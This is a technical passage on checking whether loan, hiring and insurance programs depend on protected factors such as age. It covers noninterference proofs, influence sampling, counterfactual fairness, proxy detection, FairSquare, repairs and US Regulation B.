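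| Models tested | 50 trees of depth 3 | 10 to 100 trees of depth 3 to 6 |
| Time limit | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Problems finished | 25 of 25, in 131 seconds on average | 1,552 of 3,194 |
| Best alternative tested | 9 of 25 | 721 of 3,194 |

In 15 of BoxQTE's 25 problems, inputs other than the factor could also change slightly. The other ten, where only the factor could change, took 48 seconds on average. XCount handled larger models, but it finished fewer than half of the problems with more than 400 thresholds. Nobody seems to have compared the two tools on the same models.

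XCount's experiments also covered only part of what a lender would want to know. They allowed only one threshold test to change, so for a model that compares age with 30, 40 and 50, they never compared a 25-year-old with a 60-year-old, which would change all three. A large change in the total also doesn't always change the decision, since both totals may be high enough for approval.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. Limiting the number of sensitive regions instead would work poorly, because a region counts the same whether it contains nobody or half of a bank's customers. The count seems better suited to comparing versions of one model. When Naik and colleagues increased the training penalty on extra splits in a test with the census data, the number of sensitive regions generally fell, with almost no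 loss of predictive performance.

### Estimating influence by sampling

An older approach needs only the ability to run the program. In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), Datta, Sen and Zick choose a quantity Q that describes the program's behaviour, such as its approval rate. They then replace the factor with a random draw from its own distribution, leave the other inputs alone, and see how much Q changes:

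> influence = Q with the real inputs − Q with the factor redrawn.

The result depends heavily on the choice of Q. Suppose all 100 inputs to the mixed program are equally common. The overall approval rate is 42%, and redrawing everyone's age group doesn't change it, so age has no influence on that rate. But the program approves 50% of applicants in age groups 0 to 5 and 30% of those in groups 6 to 9. Redrawing the ages makes both rates 42%, so age has an influence of 20 percentage points on the gap between them.

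Q can also describe one person. An applicant in group 7 with a score of 6 has no chance of approval, but would have a 60% chance if their age group were redrawn at random. For an applicant in group 5 with the same score, the redraw lowers the chance from 100% to 60%. The average size of these changes over all applicants is 9.6%, which is the flip rate from the random tests described earlier. An estimate from 10,000 random applicants would usually be within about 0.6 percentage points of this value.

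Some inputs matter only together, as in a classifier that accepts a case if at least two of three inputs are true. For such inputs, Datta, Sen and Zick redraw several at once and use Shapley's formula to divide the effect among them.

### The measures side by side

The table below applies four of the measures to the loan programs. The first, third and fifth columns of results assume that all inputs are equally common. The other two show how the figures for the mixed program change with the mix of applicants:

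| Measure | Score-only | Mixed, 30% of applicants score 6 or 7 | Mixed | Mixed, groups 6 to 9 are 1% of applicants | Age-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, as a share of inputs | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Fairness spread | 0% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Sensitive regions, as a share of regions | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Average influence of age | 0% | 14.4% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 48% |

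BoxQTE's result would be 100% minus the first row. In the third row, a region is sensitive if changing the age group changes the decision. Age matters in two of the mixed program's six regions, those with scores of 6 and 7. They make up a third of the regions but only a fifth of the inputs.

All four measures are 0 for the score-only program, so they give the same answer on whether a program depends on age, but they differ on how much. When older applicants are rare, the average influence of age is close to 0 because a random redraw nearly always produces another young applicant. An auditor who relied on this measure could overlook a rule that refuses every older applicant with a score of 6 or 7. The fairness spread would still reveal that rule, but not that it currently affects few older people.

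To find out how many past applicants were affected, the bank can run the program on each applicant's record with all ten age groups, so it doesn't have to choose a distribution. For a million applicants, this takes ten million runs. This gives an exact count of the people whose decision would have been different at another age, and the bank can list those it refused separately. The count doesn't cover future applicants, whose scores and ages may be distributed differently.

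## What if the factor acts through other inputs?

The score-only program never receives an applicant's age, so changing the age on an application cannot change its decision. But age may already have affected the score. If the credit agency takes postcodes into account, and older people tend to live in different areas from younger people, the score is a proxy for age and the program can treat age groups differently.

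Teuber and Beckert invented a population in which this happens. Incomes are whole numbers from 0 to 9, all equally common, and every postcode has a rating. An applicant in groups 0 to 5 has a random rating from −3 to 3, while an applicant in groups 6 to 9 has one from −1 to 5, which is two points higher on average. The score is the income plus the rating. With the same cut-offs as before, the approval rates are:

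| Program | Groups 0 to 5 | Groups 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 21% | 40% |
| Mixed | 40% | 40% |

The score-only program approves older applicants almost twice as often as younger ones. The mixed program accepts younger applicants with scores two points lower, which exactly makes up for their lower ratings.

### Causal and statistical independence

Both programs can therefore claim to be independent of age, in different senses. Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018), in *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, define the two senses precisely. For causal independence, imagine setting the factor to one value on everyone's record, leaving the other inputs alone, and counting the decisions. The counts must be the same whichever value we choose. Statistical independence is another name for demographic parity, which compares the people who really have each value:

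> Pr[D = d | G = g1] = Pr[D = d | G = g2] for every decision d.

In the postcode population, the score-only program is causally but not statistically independent of age. The mixed program's decisions are statistically independent of age, but age still affects them causally. With all ten age groups equally common, it would approve 48% of applicants if every record listed group 0, but only 29% if every record listed group 9.

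Datta and colleagues prove that noninterference implies causal independence in every population. Causal independence in a single population is weaker. The earlier program, which gives small loans to one gender and large loans to the other, has a witness pair for every amount. It is still causally independent of gender when requests are evenly spread, because it approves half of all requests whichever gender we enter.

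Causal and statistical independence are equivalent if the factor is statistically independent of the other inputs and every value of the factor occurs. People in group g1 then have the same mix of other inputs as the whole population, so looking only at them gives the same result as entering g1 on everyone's record. The postcode population doesn't meet the first condition because scores differ between age groups.

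Datta and colleagues identify causal independence as the core of the American legal rule against disparate treatment, and statistical independence as the core of the rule against disparate impact, although both legal tests have many exceptions. In employment cases about disparate impact, courts have used an 80% standard for comparing groups. The score-only program approves younger applicants at 54% of the rate for older ones.

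### Empty proofs

A checker can even certify a program that uses age directly. Suppose a loan record contains both age and birth year, and a precondition admits only records in which the two add up to the current year, 2026. The program refuses everyone over 60. No two admissible records differ only in age, because birth year determines age, so there is no witness pair and noninterference holds. It holds for every program with these inputs and this precondition, so the proof doesn't show whether this program uses age.

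In the solver's formula, the precondition appears once for each copy of the program:

```
age1 + year = 2026  and  age2 + year = 2026
and d1 = (age1 <= 60)
and d2 = (age2 <= 60)
and d1 ≠ d2
```

The first line forces the two ages to be equal, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable", just as it would for a program that ignores age. To detect this, we can replace the lines about decisions with age1 ≠ age2. If the solver still returns "unsatisfiable", the remaining lines allow no two inputs with different ages, so the original result doesn't show whether the program relies on age.

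A proof can also be partly empty. With the flag for applicants near retirement, some admissible records differ only in their age group, so this test succeeds. We have to repeat it for each of the 45 pairs of groups to find the pairs for which the proof is empty. The solver finds suitable records for the 21 pairs on the same side of the retirement boundary and none for the 24 pairs that cross it.

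Dropping the precondition doesn't solve the problem, because a program that refuses everyone born before 1966 never reads age and would still pass. As with the flag, the checker has to vary age and birth year together, so it needs a rule for computing one from the other, such as birth year = 2026 − age.

### Joining the program to a causal model

For inputs like postcode and score, the rule is less obvious, and someone has to supply a causal model. This is a set of equations that compute each fact about a person from other facts and from background variables, which stand for everything the model doesn't explain. Since the equations are themselves a small program, Teuber and Beckert join them to the decision program and check the two together. For the postcode population and the score-only program, the result is:

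```
inputs: group, income, young_rating, old_rating

if group >= 6: rating = old_rating
else: rating = young_rating
score = income + rating
if score >= 8: approve
else: refuse
```

The joined program takes age as an input, although the decision program at the end does not. The other three inputs are the background variables, and a checker holds them fixed while it changes the age group. An applicant with an income of 3, a younger rating of 2 and an older rating of 5 has a score of 5 in group 5 and a score of 8 in group 6. The program refuses the applicant in group 5 and approves the same applicant in group 6, so the two inputs are a witness pair.

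If the joined program has no witness pair, the decision program is counterfactually fair, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires that each applicant would have had the same chance of each decision in another group, after the model recomputes everything that the change affects. The standard compares chances because several combinations of background variables may fit the same applicant's record. But the applicant's actual decision is certain, so every combination that fits the record must lead to that same decision in the other group, which is noninterference for the joined program. Teuber and Beckert prove that counterfactual fairness and noninterference of the joined program are equivalent when there are two possible decisions.

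The fairness spread also carries over, and is now the share of applicants whose decision would be different if they had another age and the model recomputed their score. Take applicants with an income of 7. To reach a score of 8, they need a rating of at least 1, which 5 of the 7 older ratings meet and 3 of the 7 younger ones. The two ratings are independent draws, so the decisions differ with probability

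> 5/7 × 4/7 + 3/7 × 2/7 = 26/49.

Averaging this over all ten incomes gives 131/490, or 0.27. In the mixed program, a younger applicant with an income of 7 needs a score of only 6 and therefore a rating of at least −1. The probability falls to 5/7 × 2/7 + 5/7 × 2/7 = 20/49, and the average over all incomes is 112/490, or 0.23. Teuber and Beckert computed the same two spreads with their counting tool in under two seconds.

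When age and score were independent, the spread was 0 for the score-only program and 0.2 for the mixed one. Under the causal model, the mixed program has the smaller spread because it partly compensates for the effect of age on the score.

In Teuber and Beckert's other example, using the factor removes its influence completely. A car insurer wants to raise premiums for aggressive drivers but can't observe aggressiveness, which runs from 0 to 1. It can observe engine power, which in the model depends on both gender (0 or 1) and aggressiveness:

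> engine = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness.

If the insurer uses only engine power, a driver with gender 1 reaches the cut-off at a lower level of aggressiveness. The difference between the two levels is 3/8, close to the spread of 0.36 that Teuber and Beckert report. The second rule subtracts a correction for gender and raises the premium if

> 248 × engine − 749 × gender ≥ 1121.

Gender adds 248 × 3 = 744 through the engine and subtracts 749 directly, so the effects almost cancel. Teuber and Beckert found this rule counterfactually fair even though it reads gender, which the unfair rule does not. The remaining difference of 5 would matter only for drivers whose aggressiveness is between about 0.565 and 0.568, and the analysis includes none because it represents fractions in steps of 0.01. With finer steps, the same rule would have a tiny non-zero spread.

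### Exceptions for particular paths

Not every indirect effect is objectionable. If the applicant's house is the security for the loan, its location affects what the bank can recover, so the bank may have good reason to consider the postcode. In the classic case of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, men and women applied to different courses. Many people regard the choice of course as the applicant's own, so they don't object if it leads to different admission rates for men and women.

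A path-specific check allows such exceptions. It treats the permitted fact as another input that must be the same in both runs. In the postcode population, changing an applicant's age then doesn't change the rating or, therefore, the score. The score-only program again has a spread of 0. The mixed program has a spread of 0.19 because its decision still changes with age at scores of 6 and 7.

The choice of exception therefore determines which program seems fairer. With postcodes exempt, the score-only program passes even though it approves only 21% of younger applicants. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether people really choose where they live, and examining the program can't settle that.

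### How reliable is the causal model?

Teuber and Beckert stress that their causal models are only examples. The main practical objection to this approach is that nobody can observe what a person's postcode would have been if they were a different age, and two models can fit the same data perfectly while giving different results.

The postcode population shows how. In Teuber and Beckert's model, each applicant has one rating for being young and an unrelated one for being old. Suppose instead that each applicant has a single random number from −3 to 3, and being in groups 6 to 9 adds 2 to it. Ages, incomes, ratings and scores are then exactly as common as before, in every combination, so no amount of data could show which model is right. But the spreads are different:

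| Program | Separate ratings | Separate ratings, postcode exempt | Single rating plus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-only | 0.27 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Mixed | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0 |

Under the second model, the mixed program is counterfactually fair, because the lower cut-off for younger applicants exactly offsets the two points. Under the first model, 23% of applicants would get a different decision if they were another age. A bank could choose whichever model suits it, and nobody could use the bank's records to prove that choice wrong.

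For some factors, it isn't clear what the model should change. Datta and colleagues argue that intervening on a person's race is hard to comprehend and would probably also change their spouse, address and job. They therefore distinguish the attribute from the input that records it, and intervene only on the input. This avoids speculating about how the person's life would have differed, but it ignores any influence race has through proxies.

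A correct causal model can also fail to show that a program relies on a factor through other inputs. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters, 2023) considers an employer who tries to avoid hiring people who will take parental leave. The hiring program predicts leave from the application, for example from gender and age. Future leave does not affect the application, so changing it in the model changes nothing that the program reads. The program is therefore counterfactually fair with respect to parental leave, as is any program that reads only the application. Leave and the application are related because gender and age affect both, but the model follows only the effects of leave.

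A statistical check could show that the program hires fewer of the people who would take leave. Jørgensen and colleagues instead look for the cause in the reward the program maximises. If the reward is the quality of someone's work times the hours worked, predicting leave helps a learning algorithm get a higher reward, because leave reduces hours. They propose choosing some essential features, such as the quality of the work, and asking whether knowing about leave as well would allow a higher reward than knowing those features alone. If so, the reward is unfair. One remedy in their example is to count a person's hours relative to the average for people with the same leave.

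### Looking for proxies inside the program

In 2017, Anupam Datta and other researchers defined proxy use, which doesn't require a causal model of the population. A program uses a proxy for the factor if some part of the program both predicts the factor and influences the output. Looking at parts is more informative than looking only at inputs, as in this program:

```
if score >= 8: approve
else if score >= 6 and age_at_degree + years_since_degree < 60: approve
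else: refuse
```

The age at which someone graduated reveals little about how old they are now, but adding the years since then gives their exact age. Checking the sum would reveal this, even if a search for suspicious inputs missed it. Conversely, a program might receive a full date of birth but use only the day of the month, which has almost nothing to do with age.

To detect proxy use, a checker needs the program and a set of records that include the factor:

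1. List the parts of the program that compute a value, such as each sum, each test and each branch of a tree.
2. For each part, measure how well its value predicts the factor across the records.
3. Replace the part's value for one person with its value for another, leave everything else alone, and measure how often the decision changes.
4. Report every part that exceeds a chosen threshold on both measures.

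In this program, the sum predicts age perfectly. If scores and ages are spread as in the earlier random tests, with 40% of applicants aged 60 or older, swapping the sums of two random applicants changes the decision in 9.6% of cases, the same flip rate as before. The test "score >= 8" has a larger influence but doesn't predict age, so the checker wouldn't report it.

The number of parts limits this method. In a points system with 30 items, any group of items might together predict the factor, and there are more than a billion groups. The method's thresholds also limit it, because many weak proxies can each stay below them and still have a large total effect.

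The result also depends on how the program is written. If a table listing the decision for every combination of inputs replaces the sum, the program makes the same decisions, but no part of it computes the age any more, so the checker may find nothing.

A part can also be a proxy without making the whole program unfair. The gender correction in the insurance rule predicts gender perfectly and changes decisions, so a checker would report it. But deleting it would let gender influence decisions again through engine power, so someone has to judge each reported part before removing it.

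### Checking approval rates in a population model

If the aim is equal treatment of groups, a checker doesn't need assumptions about what would have happened to the same person in another group. It needs only a population model, which describes how common each combination of facts is. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) describe FairSquare as the first tool to verify fairness properties of programs in this way. Like a causal model, the population model is a small program. FairSquare joins it to the decision program, then compares approval rates between groups instead of looking for witness pairs.

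Their main example is the hiring program mentioned at the start, which never reads ethnicity. It hires applicants who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience minus their college's rank exceeds −5. College ranks average 25 for the majority and 30 for the minority (lower is better). To pass, the program's hiring rate for the minority must be more than 90% of its rate for the majority. It fails because it hires about 19% of the majority and 9% of the minority.

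To prove this, FairSquare treats each possible applicant as a point in space. The applicants whom the program hires form a region, and the hiring rate is the probability of landing in it. The tool finds the probability as follows:

1. An SMT solver finds a box that lies entirely inside the region.
2. The tool computes the probability of the box, which is easy because each side has fixed limits, and adds it to a running total.
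3. The solver looks for another box that doesn't overlap the earlier ones, and the tool repeats step 2.

The total is always a lower bound on the true probability. Doing the same for applicants the program rejects gives an upper bound. FairSquare stops when the bounds are close enough to decide whether the ratio meets the requirement.

Albarghouthi and colleagues repaired the hiring program by multiplying years of experience by five. FairSquare proved that the new version meets the requirement, but under the same population model, it hires about 87% of the majority and 82% of the minority. Much of the improvement in the ratio comes from hiring most applicants, which an employer with few vacancies could not do.

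They also tested 13 programs that predict high or low income from census data, including decision trees and small neural networks. They combined each program with three population models, one in which all facts are independent and two in which they are correlated. A program counted as fair if it predicted high income for women at more than 85% of the rate for men. FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 problems within 15 minutes each, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair.

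None of the four original decision trees uses sex. All four passed when the facts were independent, as the theorem about noninterference implies, but three failed under both correlated models. Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed one of the three so that it reversed 15% of its low-income decisions for women. The changed tree passed under all three models, and its accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%. It would fail a check for noninterference because it now uses sex.

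FairSquare could not finish the largest neural network under any of the models. It also failed on programs with thousands of paths, because it translates all the paths into one formula before it searches for boxes.

Teuber and Beckert cite two later approaches, a 2019 method by Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama that gives probabilistic guarantees, and Justicia (2021), which uses stochastic satisfiability. In this version of the solver's usual problem, some variables are random and the solver calculates how likely the formula is to be true. Justicia's developers followed it in 2022 with a verifier based on graphical models, networks that show how the facts about a person depend on each other.

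All these proofs are about the population model. If the bank's applicants change, or if the model leaves out a correlation, the true approval rates can differ from the proven ones. Getting the population model right is still easier than choosing a causal model, because the bank can compare the population model with its records.

### Adjusting the inputs before learning

Another approach is to remove traces of the factor from the inputs before searching for a program. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) do this for decision trees that assign unemployed people to training courses, aiming to make the assignments statistically independent of gender and nationality.

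Their method replaces each value by the value at the same rank in the whole population. For example, if a woman earned more than 30% of the women in the data, her adjusted earnings are the amount that exceeds 30% of everyone's earnings. In symbols, for an input A and a group S,

> adjusted A = F⁻¹(F_S(A)),

where F_S(A) is the share of the person's own group with a value of at most A, and F⁻¹ finds the value at that rank in the whole population. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in every group, so a person's rank carries no information about their group, and neither does the adjusted value.

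This guarantee covers only one input at a time. Suppose two yes-or-no inputs are each "yes" for half of the men and half of the women, but the two always agree for men and always disagree for women. Each input alone is independent of gender, so the method has nothing to correct. But a tree that checks whether the inputs agree can send all men to one course and all women to another.

In theory, adjusting each input given the ones before it would make all the inputs jointly independent of the group. Bearth and colleagues consider the necessary distributions too hard to estimate without strong assumptions. They instead adjust each input separately and recommend testing the resulting assignments for independence.

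They tried the method on records of 64,262 unemployed people in Switzerland, with age, past earnings and possession of a degree as the inputs. They measured the association between courses and four groups (Swiss and foreign men and women) with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Job success is the estimated number of months in work over the following 31 months:

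| Policy | Association with group | Months in work |
|---|---|---|
| Tree that may use gender and nationality | 0.459 | 17.909 |
| Tree without gender and nationality | 0.266 | 17.882 |
| Tree with adjusted inputs | 0.087 | 17.884 |
| Same course for everyone | 0 | 17.873 |

Leaving out gender and nationality removed less than half of the association, while adjusting the other inputs removed most of it. A statistical test still rejected independence for the adjusted tree. Months in work barely differ between the policies, so the adjustment did little harm in this case. But sending everyone to a computer course achieves perfect independence and reduces time in work by only another 0.011 months, about a third of a day. We can therefore learn little from these data about how much the adjustment would reduce time in work when the choice of course matters more.

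The adjustment also makes the tree hard to read, because a threshold for adjusted earnings doesn't correspond to a single salary. Bearth and colleagues convert each threshold back into ordinary units, separately for each group. The readable version may therefore have one earnings limit for Swiss women and another for Swiss men. It needs gender and nationality to choose the limit, so two people with the same age, earnings and degree may get different courses. An adjustment that brings a program closer to statistical independence can therefore create witness pairs.

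### Programs that act repeatedly

A factor can also affect decisions through the consequences of earlier ones. Suppose a bank uses the mixed program in its first year and the score-only program in its second. Each repaid loan adds a point to the customer's score. Two reliable applicants start with a score of 7, one in group 5 and the other in group 6. The mixed program lends only to the first, who repays and reaches a score of 8. In the second year, the score-only program approves the first applicant and refuses the second. A proof that the new program ignores age is correct, but the second applicant still misses out on a loan because the old program used age.

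The new program can cause the same effect in later programs. If the bank learns its next program from repayment records, those records will include no older borrowers with scores of 6 or 7, because the mixed program refused them all. The data then contain no evidence for choosing a program that approves such applicants over one that refuses them.

Age can also influence the decisions of a program that has always ignored it. Suppose the score-only program approves two applicants with a score of 8 in the first year, and both repay. One of them retires during that year, and the credit agency lowers her score to 7 because her income has fallen. The program then treats the two applicants differently in the second year.

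To describe this in general, write o₁, o₂ and so on for what the program observes at each step, and P(o₁), P(o₂) and so on for what it does. The environment then produces the next observation from the current one, the program's action and possibly the factor g:

> oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, P(oₜ), g).

If neither the first observation nor E depends on g, the factor has no influence. Two runs that differ only in g start with the same observation, so the program takes the same action in both, which leads to the same second observation, and so on. If E does depend on g, the second observations can differ, and so can every later action. To rule out such differences, a checker has to combine the program with a model of the environment and compare whole sequences of decisions.

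In the racing car that Verma and colleagues trained, the acceleration program reads only two sensors, one of which gives the car's position across the track. Suppose the separate steering program reads a third sensor. A false reading from that sensor would make the car turn differently and change its position, which the acceleration program reads a moment later. A conclusion that the third sensor doesn't affect acceleration can therefore hold for one step but fail over a whole lap.

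As with a loop, a solver can compare two runs over a fixed number of steps, but comparing them over an unlimited number requires an invariant. The simplest invariant is that both runs always have the same observation, which fails if the factor changes any observation. A weaker invariant may still work. For the score-only program, it is enough to show that the two scores are always on the same side of 8, even if they differ.

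## What does a passed check justify before deployment?

A bank that plans to use the mixed loan program can find out in less than a second whether the program has a witness pair. Deciding what to check takes much longer, and so does making sure that the checked program is the one that makes the decisions.

### A check from start to finish

The bank could work through these steps:

1. Name the factor. Here it is the age group, together with anything the bank computes from it, such as the flag for applicants near retirement.
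2. Name the output. The mixed program only approves or refuses. If the bank also sets interest rates, it needs a separate check for those.
3. List the admissible inputs, including combinations that no customer has had so far.
4. Draw the system boundary, which separates the parts that the check examines from the parts that it takes as given.
5. Choose a check that suits the program, and write down what it assumes.
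6. Run the check. If it finds a witness pair, decide whether the bank may treat the two applicants differently. If not, repair the program and run the check again.
7. Store the result with the exact version of the program, and repeat the check after every change.

With only 100 inputs, the bank can simply run them all, which reveals the 48 witness pairs. Suppose its policy forbids using age. It changes the program to approve everyone with a score of 6 or more, and a second run finds no witness pair. The certificate could then look like this:

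| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | Loan program, version 2, with the file's fingerprint |
| Factor | Age group, 0 to 9 |
| Output | Approve or refuse |
| Admissible inputs | All 100 combinations of age group and score |
| Result | No witness pair |
| Method | All 100 inputs run on the installed program |
| Taken as given | The credit score, which an outside agency computes |
| Not covered | Interest rates, loan officers' overrides, approval rates by age |
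| Valid until | Any change to the code, its inputs or the software it runs on |

The fingerprint is a number that a standard formula computes from the file. Changing a single character in the file changes the number, so anyone can tell whether the bank is still running version 2.

An outside auditor can repeat this check in full. For a larger program, the auditor would need evidence that is easier to verify than to find. Some solvers can write out the reasoning behind an "unsatisfiable" result, and a much simpler program can then check each step. Albarghouthi and colleagues suggest a similar approach for approval rates. Their tool adds up the probabilities of many boxes of applicants, and an outsider can use the list of boxes to recompute the probabilities and confirm that each box lies within the region being measured.

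Teuber and Beckert recommend publishing every assumption and limitation along with the result, so that others can check whether the assumptions hold. A bank might prefer to publish only the row with the result. Teuber and Beckert also warn that engineers may be tempted to run a standard tool and put a "seal" on their software without understanding or publishing what the proof assumes. In this certificate, a reader who notices that the score is taken as given can ask the agency whether the score uses age. Publication can also expose errors, as when an outside reader found the counterexample to Teuber and Beckert's own claim about exceptions.

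The wage-tax study covered a program in real use, but the versions analysed were ones the ministry had already published, so it is not an example of an organisation holding back a program until it passed such a check. The learned models in the tree-ensemble studies were research examples.

### From the checked program to the deployed system

A narrow system boundary makes the check easier but leaves more for the bank to establish in other ways. Data preparation often falls outside the boundary. Suppose some applications arrive without a credit score, and a script fills in the average score for the applicant's age group, which is 7 for groups 0 to 5 and 5 for groups 6 to 9. The repaired program never reads age, but among applicants without a score, it now approves younger ones and refuses older ones. If the bank treats the script as the first part of the program and checks everything from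 the application form onwards, the check will find a witness pair.

The bank can't read the credit agency's code, so it can't do this with the agency's software. If the agency receives neither the applicant's age nor anything computed from it, changing the age on the application can't change the score. Otherwise, the bank could ask to send the agency pairs of test records that differ only in age. If no decision changes, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the flip rate.

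Libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, are usually easier to check because their code is available. But verification tools often replace a library function with a short description of what it should do. Someone has to test or prove that the function matches its description, and the bank has to keep using the same version.

A proof about source code also may not hold for the compiled program, the machine instructions that the computer runs. In the earlier program with three risk charges, the order of the additions determined who got a loan. Some compiler settings allow the compiler to change that order to make the program run faster. The bank can turn those settings off, or use a compiler such as CompCert, for the language C, which has a mathematical proof that its output behaves like the source code. For a small program, it is simpler to run every input on the compiled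 version.

If loan officers can overrule the program, analyzing the code cannot show that age has no influence on the final decision. The bank could hide applicants' ages from the officers, although graduation dates may still reveal them. It could also test the officers with invented applications that differ only in age. An officer who saw both versions might notice the similarity, so each version should go to a different officer, chosen at random. With enough applications, a difference in approval rates would show that age matters to the officers as a group, but finding no difference could only put an upper limit on how large the effect might be.

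The gap left by later updates is the easiest to close if the bank's system automatically compares the program's fingerprint with the one on the certificate and blocks any version that doesn't match. The fingerprint has to cover the learned numbers as well as the code, because retraining may change only the numbers.

### Keeping a neural network inside the system

A proof about a surrogate program doesn't cover the network that it imitates. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by using both at once. In one of their examples, a network has to keep a pendulum upright. They learn a simple program from the network:

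> push = −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular speed.

Zhu and colleagues then prove that this program keeps the pendulum within a set of safe states. When the system runs, the network proposes each push, and the program's push replaces any that would take the pendulum out of that set. They call this arrangement a shield. In their pendulum simulations, the program's push was never needed, and across their test systems the shield typically added no more than a few percent to the running time.

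This shield works because one proposed push is enough to show whether the next state is safe. A single loan decision can't show whether the network uses age, so a bank would need a different kind of shield. The bank could run the network on each applicant's record ten times, once with each of the ten age groups. If all ten decisions agree, the bank uses that decision. If they don't, it uses the decision of a program known to ignore age. The ten runs are the same whatever the applicant's recorded age is, so the final decision can't depend on it.

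A method that takes less compute is to enter age group 0 for everyone and run the network once per applicant. This also removes dependence on the age field, but the network then treats every applicant as if they were in the youngest group. Neither method affects proxies, such as an age mentioned in an applicant's letter.

### Repairing a program that fails

The bank can repair a program by deleting the factor, editing the rules another way, or rerunning the search with a constraint. If it deletes the factor, it must decide what takes the factor's place. Fixing the age group at 0 turns the mixed program into one that approves scores of 6 and above, while fixing it at 9 gives one that approves only scores of 8 and above. Both programs ignore age, but the first approves 50 of the 100 inputs and the second only 30.

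Deleting a factor can also change how the rest of the program behaves. Hu and colleagues present their scheduling programs as easy to edit, and the share of free machines can be removed from the one shown earlier by setting its weight to 0 in both tests. In the first test, that weight is −0.84, so removing it raises the sum by 0.84 times the share of free machines. The program will then choose the job with the most work left more often. Replacing the share with its average value would change the sums less, but the other weights might still need tuning.

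*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2020) describes an automatic method that looks for the smallest change in a model's decisions that makes the model meet a fairness requirement. The method uses a MaxSMT solver, which must satisfy some constraints and satisfies the others as far as possible. The paper claims the method finds a repair whenever one exists.

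The same idea can remove witness pairs. For the mixed program, the solver must give all age groups the same decision at each score while keeping as many of the 100 original decisions as possible. At scores of 6 and 7, approving everyone changes eight decisions and refusing everyone changes twelve, so the solver approves everyone. But if we count applicants instead of inputs, and 70% of the applicants with these scores are in groups 6 to 9, refusing everyone changes fewer decisions. The smallest change keeps whichever decision the larger group already gets, and a group's size isn't a good reason to grant or refuse a loan.

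Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018), in *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, combine repair with further learning. Their framework, MORL, repeats four steps:

1. Extract a program from a trained network.
2. Repair the program, by hand or with a solver.
3. Train a network to imitate the repaired program.
4. Improve that network with ordinary reinforcement learning.

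They tried it on the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with decision trees from VIPER as the programs. They started with a tree that performed badly and edited it by hand, for example to make the cart move in the direction the pole was leaning. This gave them programs at three levels of performance. The average rewards, out of a maximum of 200, were:

| Program | Program itself | Network that imitates it | Network after brief further training |
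|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.28 | 10.64 | 38.65 |
| Partly repaired | 104.0 | 66 | 79.03 |
| Nearly optimal | 200.0 | 185 | 176.8 |

Training from the original program took about ten times as long to reach nearly optimal performance as training from the repaired ones. The experiment shows that a few sensible edits can speed up a network's training, but not that a property of the repaired program survives the last two steps. The best program lost reward in both steps.

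A bank that used MORL to remove age would face this problem because the loop ends with a network. If the network still receives the age group and using it increases the reward, the fourth step could train the network to use age again. The bank could withhold age from the network, use a shield, or stop after the second step and deploy the repaired program.

Running the search again lets the whole program adapt to the constraint. But the search can also replace age with a proxy, such as the flag for applicants near retirement. The bank should therefore compare approval rates before and after any repair, even if the new program has no witness pairs.

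A simple edit can also make the rates less equal. In the population where postcodes affect credit scores, each of the two repairs opens a gap:

| Program | Groups 0 to 5 | Groups 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 40% | 40% |
| Approve scores of 6 and above | 40% | 60% |
| Approve scores of 8 and above | 21% | 40% |

The bank also needs to know how much accuracy it has lost. Repayment records would be the best measure, but the bank has none for the older applicants whom the mixed program refused. It could start by lending to a limited number of older applicants with scores of 6 or 7 and seeing how many repay.

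### Rules on using a factor

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds that include race, religion, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. One section, *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, sets out which information a lender may use. It doesn't require lenders to prove anything about their programs, but a proof could be useful evidence that a lender has followed some of the rules.

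The rule that most closely matches this check says that, with some exceptions, a lender must not consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction. A proof that sex never changes the decision supports the claim that the lender follows this rule, but only for that decision, since the lender could still use sex to set the interest rate.

The rule may also forbid programs that a causal analysis would favour. The insurance program described earlier reads gender to cancel gender's influence through engine power. A loan program that read sex to cancel its influence in the same way would still be considering sex.

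For age, noninterference is stricter than the regulation. A statistically sound credit scoring system may use age as long as it treats applicants aged 62 or over at least as favourably as younger ones. So if a program accepts a lower score from older applicants, the rule permits the resulting witness pairs. The mixed program would break the rule if its groups corresponded to decades of age, because it would refuse a 65-year-old with a score of 6 and approve a 45-year-old with the same score.

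A solver can check for the harmful direction alone. With the applicants' ages in years and all their other inputs equal, it would look for values that satisfy:

```
age1 < 62  and  age2 >= 62
and d1 = approve  and  d2 = refuse
```

If no counterexamples exist, the program never refuses anyone aged 62 or over whom it would have approved at a younger age. A lawyer would have to confirm that the formula being checked captures the legal rule. The lender would also have to show that its scoring system is statistically sound, which depends on borrower data as well as the code.

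Other systems may use age only to assess something relevant to repayment, such as whether the applicant's income will last until the loan ends. This resembles the earlier exception for loans that run past retirement. But the official comments require case-by-case evaluation, so a program that applies one retirement rule to everyone might not qualify.

### Rules on unequal effects

For decades, Regulation B also contained an "effects test", under which a neutral rule could be unlawful if it disproportionately disadvantaged a protected group without a legitimate justification. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed this test on the grounds that the Act doesn't authorise it. The rule took effect on 21 July.

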